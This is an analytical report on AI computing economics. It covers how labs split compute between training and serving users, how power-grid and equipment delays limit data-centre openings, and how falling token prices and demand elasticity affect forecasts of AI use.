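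Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, the ones that directly produced released models. The largest, for GPT-4.5, used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that all final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training budget, or about 7% of its total spending on computing. The rest of the research and training budget paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

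Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published accounts when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of the research and training budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments often leave chips idle.

Serving has since taken a larger share at OpenAI:

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving users | Serving share |
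|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The figures for Anthropic and the Chinese developers come from Epoch AI's analysis of company spending. Anthropic's serving cost is inferred from its reported revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40% (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers).

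OpenAI's audited accounts offer a check on its 2025 split. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion against $13 billion of revenue. *上市前“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (财联社, 2026), from a Chinese news agency, adds that about $19 billion went to research and development and nearly $6 billion to sales, marketing and other costs. The remaining $9 billion or so was presumably the cost of serving customers. Some of that would be for things other than computing, so $8 billion for computing to serve customers fits well.

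For 2026, the best new evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Press reports of the prospectus don't split computing costs between serving and research, but these totals put some limits on the split. Serving must have become cheaper relative to revenue since 2025, when it cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate it would have cost $7 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing. At a gross margin of 60%, serving would take 83% of the computing budget, and at 80% it would take 41%.

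The half-year figures point towards an increase in serving's share of compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose 3.8-fold from the first half of 2025, while revenue rose 14-fold, so revenue per dollar of that expense rose 3.7-fold. If serving had a 40% share in early 2025, moving every chip to serving would explain only a 2.5-fold rise. Higher prices or more efficient serving must account for the remaining factor of at least 1.5. A serving share of 50–75% in mid-2026 is a reasonable working range, but nobody outside the company can narrow it much.

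These shares greatly affect a supply estimate. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were operating if installation took a quarter. If language models used 40–70% of those and half of that computing served users, then 3.2 to 5.6 million H100-equivalents were serving users, or 16–28% of the chips sold. The 40–70% range is an assumption, and its lower end is close to the five developers' share. Half may be too low a share for serving users outside the leading labs, where many companies run models that others trained. That could also explain why Litowitz and colleagues estimate a much lower training share than the labs' figures, at 30–40% of AI's electricity.

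### Why the line is blurred

These splits follow companies' accounts, which classify computing by its purpose. The chips may be doing the same work in both categories.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of training that relies on inference. A developer has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful ones more likely. The model writes its attempts using decode, the same operation that produces answers for customers. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning inference-heavy and assume that it uses a smaller fraction of a chip's peak speed than other training does. Developers also have models write synthetic data, meaning text or solved problems for training other models. Both kinds of work produce tokens that no customer requested.

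The same token can count as deployment for one company and research for another. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's token totals would include those exchanges as apparent customer use, even though they reflect a competitor's research programme rather than wider use of AI.

Researchers' use of agents inside labs makes inference even harder to separate from research. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The figure was $14 in late March and over $600 by mid-August, according to Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenAI's earlier report. In August the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, and the agents together worked 3.14 eight-hour days for each human workday. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates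 that researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month.

A rough calculation shows how large this could become:

1. At the Claude Opus prices in the earlier estimate of token demand, $60 buys a million output tokens and 25 million input tokens. A researcher with $2,400 a day therefore gets about 1 billion tokens.
2. Suppose a lab has 2,000 such researchers. They use 2.1 trillion tokens a day.
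3. OpenAI's API was handling 15 billion tokens a minute in spring 2026, or 21.6 trillion a day. The researchers' use equals about a tenth of that.

At list prices, the researchers' use would be worth $1.75 billion a year, or 3.5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. The cost to the lab would be lower, since list prices include its profit. But the calculation uses a median, and the mean is probably much higher, since the top tenth of researchers were already spending over $7,000 a day in August.

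Estimates of electricity use or of the number of chips needed for inference should include the inference used for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and internal agents, but estimates of how widely people use AI should leave it out. This inference matters for forecasts of capability because it helps build the next model.

### Moving a fifth of the fleet

A hypothetical lab has a million H100-equivalents, split equally between research and serving. Each serving chip is assumed to produce a round 500 output tokens a second. The lab then finishes a large training programme and moves a fifth of its whole fleet from research to serving.

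| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the fleet | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| Research and training | 500,000 | 300,000 | −40% |
| Serving users | 500,000 | 700,000 | +40% |
| Output tokens per second | 250 million | 350 million | +40% |

If tokens served rise 40% in one quarter with no new chips, an analyst who annualises the change gets 1.4⁴, or 3.8-fold growth a year. That is close to the 4- to 6-fold rates in the published token counts, so it would not look odd.

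An analyst who assumes that the serving share is still 50% would conclude that the lab had bought 400,000 more H100-equivalents. At OpenAI's mix of chips, those would need about 420 megawatts of IT power that doesn't exist. If the analyst projects the growth forward, the error grows, because serving started with half of the fleet. Reallocation alone can therefore at most double the lab's tokens, and only by stopping all research. When the next training programme starts and the chips return to training, tokens served fall by 29%, which could look like a collapse in demand.

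The size of the jump depends on the starting split. At OpenAI's 2024 serving share of 26%, moving a fifth of the fleet to serving would raise tokens by 77%. OpenAI actually made a shift of similar size, but while its fleet was growing. Between 2024 and 2025 its total spending on computing rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, while its spending on serving rose about 4.5-fold. The growth in total spending accounts for a factor of 2.4 in that rise, and the change in the split accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

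Comparing tokens with IT power over the same months helps catch such a shift. If tokens jump while power stays flat, the lab has either moved chips or become more efficient. A price cut or a faster model at about the same time would point to efficiency. A major model release can also be an early sign of a shift, because the lab may then have chips to spare.

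## Judging whether electricity supply will limit AI

A chip adds nothing to inference capacity until it is installed in a finished building with power. Electricity could hold AI back because a country generates too little of it, or because developers can't get it delivered to their sites in time. For the United States, the evidence for delivery delays is much stronger than the evidence for a generation shortage. Data centres used under 5% of the country's electricity in 2024, but in some places developers wait more than five years for a power connection, which is longer than Smith and colleagues expect an AI server to last.

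### From a plot of land to running chips

A data center developer needs land with planning permission, a building with cooling, a grid connection or on-site generators, and transformers to lower the voltage. Engineers then test the power and cooling under load, a stage called commissioning, before the chips start running.

**Land and building.** The largest sites take one to two years, on Epoch AI's count.

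To connect a data center to the grid, the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new load, then builds whatever is missing. S&P Global estimates the wait for a connection at six years or more in key American markets.

Proposed power plants also have to queue to connect to the grid. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, writing in Fortune (2026), puts this queue at over 2,600 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of all existing American plants. Like the data-centre queues, this figure overstates what developers will build.

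Gas turbine manufacturers have backlogs until 2030, according to Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power*. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that the turbine market was flat for a decade, so manufacturers are skeptical of requests for many times more machines.

Delivery times for electrical transformers have grown from months to years, according to *The Great Power Up* by Foley, an American law firm. *The Real AI Bottleneck*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk, relays a Bloomberg report that two finished data centres in Silicon Valley stood idle because they lacked transformers.

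**Commissioning.** You allows one or two quarters between the sale of a chip and the start of its work, which includes delivery and installation.

Most of these steps overlap, so the slowest one sets the opening date. Suppose the building takes 18 months, transformers 30 and a grid connection 60, followed by 4 months of commissioning. The site opens after 64 months, and finishing the building six months earlier would not change that. If the developer instead installs generators that arrive within a year, the transformers become the slowest step and the site opens after 34 months. With enough money and a suitable site, a data centre can open much sooner. Ostrovsky reports that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

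### How much power the chips will need

Chip sales can be converted into gigawatts in four steps:

1. Project the sales. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 13 million were sold that year. At 2.5-fold growth, they sell 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027.
2. Find the power per unit. Abilene's buildings peak at 2.9 kilowatts per chip, and each chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, which gives 1.15 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.
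3. Allow for better chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain in hardware efficiency at roughly 40% a year, which lowers the figure to 0.82 kilowatts for 2026 and 0.59 for 2027.
4. Multiply, then add the result to the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates for all the chips sold through 2025.

| Year | Sold (million H100-equivalents) | kW per H100-equivalent | Power for that year's chips (GW) | Power for all chips sold (GW) |
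|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 1.15 | 15 | 30 |
| 2026 | 33 | 0.82 | 27 | 57 |
| 2027 | 83 | 0.59 | 49 | 106 |

If sales only doubled each year, the total at the end of 2027 would be 83 gigawatts. Both totals are peak facility power, assuming no old chips retire.

A forecast from Gartner, a market research firm, provides a rough check on the table. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports that Gartner expects AI servers to use 258 terawatt-hours in 2027, an average of 29 gigawatts. The table implies an average of about 57 gigawatts of IT power that year. The two figures agree if servers draw about half their maximum power on average, which is between the 39% in Smith and colleagues' model and Epoch AI's 60–80% for large sites.

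Litowitz and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing at 50–60%. On that basis, the United States needs 14 to 16 gigawatts for the chips sold in 2026 and 25 to 29 for those sold in 2027. According to Stonepeak's *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America*, 16 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity are due to open this year, but only about 5 are under construction. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and stands to gain from alarm about supply. Even so, if little more than 5 gigawatts opened, most of the year's chips would have to go into older buildings, go abroad or wait to be installed.

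China, by contrast, has ample electricity. It connected 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to Delaware Valley Journal. Most of that was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated output, but even a quarter of it would cover the 106 gigawatts in the table. But China lacks chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

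### The case that power is the limit

Companies that buy AI chips have said they are short of power. Satya Nadella said on a podcast in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Stonepeak cites an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders that Microsoft can't fill because of power constraints. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* quotes Sam Altman's answer when asked what would do most to speed up the supply of compute, which was "Electrons." *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity.

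The clearest evidence from the grid itself is a capacity auction held by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Northern Virginia. Every year PJM pays power plant owners to be available in a future year and pays customers who promise to cut their use when supply is tight. PJM (2026) announced in July that its auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of the reliability requirement. It secured 149,182 megawatts in total, so the shortfall is 4.4% of the requirement.

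PJM's capacity price reached the regulators' cap of about $325 per megawatt per day. High prices are meant to attract new plants, but *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reports only about 525 megawatts of new resources, less than half of the Abilene campus's peak draw. The cap may be part of the reason, since PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) warns that a price cap can reduce investment in supply. Data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from PJM's last four auctions, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

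But PJM buys enough to cover rare extremes, so the 4.4% auction shortfall means thinner reserves in the worst hours of 2028/29, not a blackout. PJM's method for working out how much it needs is also disputed. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that errors in the original will have cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells access to the rebuilt model.

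Reliability assessments in 2026 were less alarming than the auctions. NERC found no high-risk regions for the summer, though analysts called this a reprieve (Larson, 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*). In November, NERC expected demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions over the winter, but its president said the outlook for resources had improved (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). The worst warnings are for later years. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* cites an ERCOT forecast that its Texas grid won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028.

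### New rules for large loads

Regulators are now trying to connect data centres faster without endangering other customers' supply. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change how they connect customers above 50 megawatts (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). The orders set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, whereas the American Action Forum, a think tank, estimates that a general rule would have taken two to five years.

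Several of the new arrangements let data centres connect sooner if they accept interruptible power. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to create a temporary service for data centres built beside power plants, which can connect before the utility finishes its upgrades if they accept cuts to their supply until then (Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*). In July 2026 PJM's board proposed its own curtailment plan and a special auction to buy the missing capacity (Howland 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). Texas law requires large loads to cut their use in grid emergencies, according to Compute Law Blog's *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers*. For a forecaster, these rules mean that capacity arrives earlier but has slightly lower utilisation. They won't help sites that still need a substation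 until 2027 at the earliest.

### The case that buyers can pay their way out

In the December 2025 article *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI researchers Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Their main economic argument is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so buyers can afford expensive power if it comes quickly. Ostrovsky similarly argues that operators who are prepared to pay for chips can probably pay for power.

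An H100 and its part of the server and network draw 1,453 watts, or 1.74 kilowatts at a PUE of 1.2. American industrial customers pay 7–8 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Litowitz and colleagues, so the electricity for an hour at full power costs about 13 cents. That is 6.5% of the $2 hourly rent that Epoch AI used in 2025. If half the rent were the owner's profit, electricity would be 13% of the owner's costs. Tripling the electricity price would add 26 cents an hour and raise the rent by 13%, and a price five times the normal level would raise it by 26%.

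Based on OpenAI's accounts, electricity is probably an even smaller share of its computing costs. The company used an estimated 6.8 to 9.1 terawatt-hours in 2025, which would have cost $510–680 million at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 3–4% of the $16.3 billion it spent on computing. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) assumes that electricity is 25% of OpenAI's cost of serving users, which is too high by a factor of about five. If serving users cost $8 billion and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 25% share would buy 20 terawatt-hours, more than twice what the whole company probably used, including for training.

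Delay costs far more than expensive power. Dividing $2 by 1.74 kilowatt-hours shows that each kilowatt-hour brings in about $1.15 of rent. An owner whose chips sit in storage for a year therefore loses about $10,000 of rent per kilowatt. Paying triple for electricity costs an extra $1,300 per kilowatt per year. A company that has already bought its chips would do better to pay triple for seven years than to wait one year for cheap power. (If it hasn't bought them yet, waiting costs it only the profit it would have made.)

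Paying for on-site solar is one way to get power sooner. Running one kilowatt day and night from panels that average 20% of their rated output takes 5 kilowatts of panels and roughly 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries. At $1 per watt for installed panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, that costs $8,600, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour when spread over 20 years at 8% interest. This is not much above the industrial price. But one night's storage won't last through a cloudy week, so the site also needs gas or a grid connection, and supplying a gigawatt from solar would take over 100 square kilometres of panels.

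Gas is the usual choice, and the two sides disagree about how quickly spending can increase the supply of equipment. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the country can build the plants and pipelines it needs, with a 10–20% rise in gas production, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Turbine backlogs until 2030 cast doubt on that. A rich buyer can outbid another customer for a place in the queue, use smaller engines or pay for second-hand machines, but until factories expand, each turbine that goes to a data centre is one that a utility doesn't get. By the IEA's count, construction hasn't started on most planned on-site gas plants, so many will probably be late too. The plants also need gas delivered to them, and NERC warned that pipeline limits could cause shortfalls this winter in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England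 (Walton, 2026, in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

The cost argument is strong for a single company and weaker for the whole industry. It holds best over three years or more, when manufacturers have had time to respond.

### Using the grid's spare hours

Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so most of the time they have plants standing idle. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, asked how much new load could use that slack. They took several years of hourly demand in 22 grid regions, which together cover about 95% of the country's peak. They then added a constant new load to each region and cut it back whenever the total would have exceeded the region's past seasonal peak. The permitted cuts determine how much load fits:

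| Share of the new load's yearly energy that it gives up | New load that fits |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

The 76 gigawatts would more than cover the 39 to 45 gigawatts that, on the earlier projection, the United States is likely to need for chips sold in 2026 and 2027. A load that gives up 0.25% of its energy over a year loses the equivalent of only 22 hours at full power. In the study, the cuts are spread over about 85 hours a year, so the average cut is about a quarter of the load's power. S&P Global cites a test in which Nvidia's flexible data-centre design cut power by 25% during grid stress without interrupting critical work. Waiting a year for a connection would lose about 400 times as much operating time as these cuts.

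The study assumes that existing plants can always supply the past peak, that the new load can sit anywhere in its region, and that data centre operators will cut their use whenever the grid needs it. It leaves out the limits of individual power lines. Data centres cluster, and spare capacity elsewhere in the region doesn't help a site whose local substation is full. Plant retirements also reduce spare capacity. PJM, already short of its reserve target for 2028/29, would have less room for new load than its past peaks suggest.

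Grid operators also object that flexible demand, though useful when they control its timing, is dangerous when each site acts by itself. If a disturbance makes many data centres switch to backup power at once, the grid loses a large load within seconds, and the surplus power can destabilise it. NERC issued its highest level of alert about such losses (Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*). In November 2026, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC for reliability requirements on computing loads (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

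Data centres have had little reason to cut demand during shortages. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that markets can pay power plants to cut output in a surplus, but no framework pays large consumers to cut demand in a shortage. Inference is also harder to move than training. Heim notes that it spikes when everyone is awake, and the grid's worst hours fall in the same part of the day. A company can send requests to another region or serve them with a smaller model, but it has less room to do so when it runs many agents working to deadlines. A cautious forecast might count a third of the Duke study's 76 gigawatts, about 25 gigawatts, as usable by 2028. That fraction is a judgement, and signed contracts for interruptible power would be the best reason to raise it.

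### Telling which limit binds

Running capacity can't exceed what either chips or powered buildings allow:

*running capacity = the smaller of (chips delivered × power per chip) and (powered building space)*

The calculation has to be done separately for each region because one region may have spare buildings while another has chips in storage. The signals below help distinguish the two limits.

| Signal | If power binds | If chips bind |
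|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | increasing | few |
| Finished halls with power | full, with tenants waiting | empty |
| Rent for running chips | high | high |
| Price and delivery time of new chips | falling | high and long |
| Premium for a site that already has power | large and growing | small |
| Late openings | blamed on utilities, transformers or turbines | blamed on chip deliveries |
| Older chips | owners retire them to free power | owners keep running them |

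High chip rents and usage limits, such as those that Anthropic's heaviest users complained about in March 2026, show that computing is scarce but not why. To find the cause, a forecaster needs to compare the rental price of chips already in use with the price of new ones. If rents rise while chip makers' order backlogs shrink, the likely cause is a shortage of buildings or power.

Opening dates are the easiest of these signals to track. Stonepeak reports that 26% of the capacity expected last year was delayed, and developers pushed back another 10% with little notice. Three of the five gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI forecast for 2026 were late. But sites can open late for many reasons, from weather to a customer's change of plan, so a delay is evidence about power only if its cause is stated.

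As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that chips are still the main limit on AI worldwide. Memory and packaging have held back chip production, and Heim says the few companies that can build memory factories are fully booked. Chip makers also keep selling more computing power each quarter, and buyers would soon stop ordering if tens of gigawatts of chips were sitting in storage. Power determines which sites open and when, and it has probably limited some companies, including Microsoft. It could become the main limit in 2027, when the amount of new power that chips need each year nearly doubles while lead times on the American grid barely change. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* similarly predicted in 2024 that ever-larger training runs would be limited first by power and then by chip manufacturing.

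### What a year's delay would do

Power delays reduce computing capacity by a smaller percentage than they reduce available power, because data centers that open late get newer, more efficient chips. The table compares four cases, using the power per chip from the earlier projection.

| Case | End of 2026 (million H100-equivalents) | End of 2027 | Shortfall at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new power arrives on time | 53 | 137 | none |
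| A third of each year's new power comes a year late | 42 | 113 | 18% |
| New power stays at 27 GW a year | 53 | 99 | 28% |
| All new power comes a year late | 20 | 66 | 52% |

For instance, if all 27 gigawatts due in 2026 arrive in 2027, they would power 46 million H100-equivalents of that year's chips instead of 33 million H100-equivalents of older chips. The total would be 66 million, about half of what it would be without the delay.

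The case in which a third of the power arrives late is closest to the slippage that Stonepeak reports. Capacity is lower in the first year, but growth then returns to its former rate because sites delayed from one year offset the next year's delays. Capacity grows 2.7-fold in 2027, against 2.6-fold with no delays. The trend that forecasters extrapolate therefore already includes a steady rate of slippage, and subtracting it again would count it twice. A ceiling on new power slows growth for longer. If the ceiling is 27 gigawatts a year, growth in 2027 falls to 1.9-fold, and it keeps falling as long as the ceiling stays in place.

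These cases treat the world as one grid. In practice, companies would move chips to places with enough power, such as the Gulf states, and chip makers would sell fewer chips if customers couldn't power them.

### Local opposition

Local residents can stop a data center that has power, chips and funding. Roko's Basilisk puts the planned American investment that local opposition has blocked or delayed at over $60 billion. If that includes chips, it would buy about 1 gigawatt at the price of OpenAI's Stargate project, which Epoch AI expects to exceed 9 gigawatts for $500 billion. If it covers only land and buildings, it could represent several gigawatts. Both amounts are small compared with the 39 to 45 gigawatts needed for two years of chips, though the blocked or delayed investment has been growing.

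People object to data centres because of noise, water use, pollution and, above all, higher bills. The evidence that data centres raise bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's estimate that they caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in PJM's region in early 2026, but prices in Texas, which also has many data centres, rose much less. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, attributes such differences to how regions pay for generating capacity. Voters may block a project even if it would not raise their bills.

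A forecast should account for local opposition separately from power shortages, because the remedies for slow power can increase opposition. xAI got its Memphis site running quickly by installing gas turbines, and nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighbourhoods spiked afterwards. Paying more for electricity doesn't win a planning vote either. A simple method is to give each planned site a probability of refusal and assume that most refused projects reappear elsewhere a year or two later. A one-year planning dispute doesn't further delay a site that is already waiting five years for a grid connection, so the two delays shouldn't be added together.

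## Forecasting demand and the scale of deployment

Chips and electricity limit how much AI the world can run, but customers may not buy all of it at the prices companies charge. Demand is harder to forecast than supply because it depends on what the models can do and how quickly firms find uses for them. Forecasters usually extend a past growth rate, multiply separate estimates of users, tasks and tokens, or calculate how much AI the chips could serve and assume that customers will buy it.

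### Three ways to forecast demand

Extending a trend takes one measurement and one growth rate:

*future use = use now × (growth per year)^(number of years)*

Extrapolating past growth works for a few quarters, as long as whatever drove the growth continues, but it fails badly when the growth started from almost nothing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that OpenRouter's traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. Another year at that rate would take OpenRouter to 9.6 billion tokens a second, about twice what Exponential View estimated for all providers together in early 2026.

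Trends also break when people start using AI for something new. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominate commercial inference. A trend fitted to chat tokens in mid-2025 would have missed most of that growth.

A component forecast multiplies separate estimates of the number of users, tasks per user, tokens per task and compute per token.

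Suppose, to use invented numbers, that over a year the number of users grows 1.5-fold, each user sets twice as many tasks, each task takes twice as many tokens, and smaller models halve the compute per token. Token use then grows sixfold and compute threefold. The forecaster can replace any of the four estimates when better data arrives, which isn't possible when extrapolating a single trend.

The drawback is that the errors multiply. If each of the four estimates could be off by a factor of two and the errors are unrelated, the result is typically off by a factor of about four. If all four are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 16. Errors in the same direction are quite likely, because a better model attracts new users and leads existing users to give it longer tasks.

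A supply-based forecast estimates how many tokens a given stock of chips can produce. This upper limit is a good forecast as long as customers want every token, which has been roughly true so far. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, still describes demand as outstripping supply. The forecast will be too high if companies build more capacity than customers will pay for, leaving some chips idle. It can also be too low, because better software lets the same chips produce more tokens.

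The three methods work best together. The forecaster should expect rationing or higher prices if the component forecast exceeds the supply limit, and lower prices or idle chips if it falls below. In either case, the next step is to forecast the price.

### How fast a given performance gets cheaper

A token from a better model is a different product, so a price trend has to hold quality constant. Epoch AI does this by fixing a benchmark score and finding the cheapest model that reached it at each date. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) applies this method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price after a year is 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of what it was, a 13-fold fall.

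The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price falls 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. In their example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in price.

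Projecting that early rate forward is a mistake. At 75-fold a year, the price would fall 5,600-fold in two years, but if the quarterly decline slows steadily from 66% to 32%, it would fall about 350-fold.

Economists who build price indices find much slower declines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that quality-adjusted prices on OpenRouter fell about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched the posted prices of thousands of models to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Zhu found that the price of a token of given quality fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when developers released cheaper models. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so an index that follows each model separately fell only 7% a year.

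These estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while the indices cover the whole market, including the expensive models that many customers choose. Epoch AI's rate is the better guide to what today's performance will cost next year, while the indices are closer to the price change an average customer sees.

Benchmarks can also distort the results of both methods. Zhu found that six of nine linking benchmarks gave results consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. Under two of three statistical treatments, excluding those six lowered the estimated decline by 0.40 to 0.51 log units a year, most of the original effect. Model rankings barely changed, so a benchmark can rank models well and still be a poor measure of how much better one is than another.

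Zhu found no clear evidence that the quality-adjusted price of completed tasks fell. This can't refute Epoch AI's result, because it covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options and uses token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026.

The average price people pay has fallen less than any of these rates suggest because customers tend to upgrade to more capable models. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) summarises a talk by the economist Andrey Fradkin, who found that average prices weighted by usage stayed fairly flat while the price per unit of intelligence fell. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a German newsletter, quotes a 2026 journal article in which Fradkin and two co-authors measured the upgrading. The median intelligence score of the models customers used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A revenue forecast should therefore use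 the average price customers pay, because cutting revenue 13-fold a year for falling prices would make the forecast far too low.

### What cheaper tokens do to spending

When something gets cheaper, people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use rises so much that total spending or energy use goes up, they call it the Jevons paradox. Which one happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity *ε*,

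*tokens after ÷ tokens before = (price before ÷ price after)^ε*

*spending after ÷ spending before = (price before ÷ price after)^(ε − 1)*

A hypothetical service sells 1 trillion tokens a day at $1 per million, earning $1 million a day. The price then falls to $0.10 per million.

| | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 6.3 trillion | 15.8 trillion |
| Spending per day | $0.63 million | $1.58 million |
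| Compute, if each token now takes a tenth of the computing | 0.63 times as much | 1.58 times as much |
| Compute, if the company only cut its profit margin | 6.3 times as much | 15.8 times as much |

When prices fall tenfold, spending falls by more than a third with one elasticity and rises by more than half with the other. The effect on compute also depends on why the price fell. If the model became more efficient, compute changes in line with spending. If the company accepted a lower profit, or its chips became cheaper, compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A forecaster who knows only that prices fell tenfold can't tell whether demand for chips will grow 16-fold or shrink.

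Measured price elasticities of demand are close to one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run values just above one for language models and concluded that the Jevons paradox had limited scope. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut raises spending by 26%. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for ordinary cloud computing. The estimate for Amazon's service in 2013 was 1.2, and more recent estimates are 0.5 and a range of 0.63 to 0.94.

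Falling prices therefore explain little of the growth in AI spending. Zhang and colleagues report that paid revenue on OpenRouter grows about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, while quality-adjusted prices fall 3.3-fold. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would have to be about 3. At an elasticity of 1.1, the price fall raises revenue only 1.13-fold. The remaining growth, more than tenfold, comes from better models, new products, new customers, and developers who moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere.

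These short-run estimates may miss part of the long-run response, because a firm needs time to build new software around a cheaper model. They could also overstate the effect on the whole market, because some of the customers a model gains when its price falls come from rivals. A reasonable forecast uses an elasticity between 0.8 and 1.5 and estimates separately how much demand would grow at constant prices.

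### Testing the claim of a shortage

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that a "compute crunch" was near because demand at a fixed model size and price was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow 2.9-fold each year.

The tenfold rate is the weaker of the two. Published token counts outside China have recently grown about 4- to 6-fold a year, and they measure tokens that companies served. A company that serves ten times as many tokens as the year before had the capacity to do so, through new chips, idle chips, smaller models or better software, so growth in tokens served can't show by itself that demand exceeded supply.

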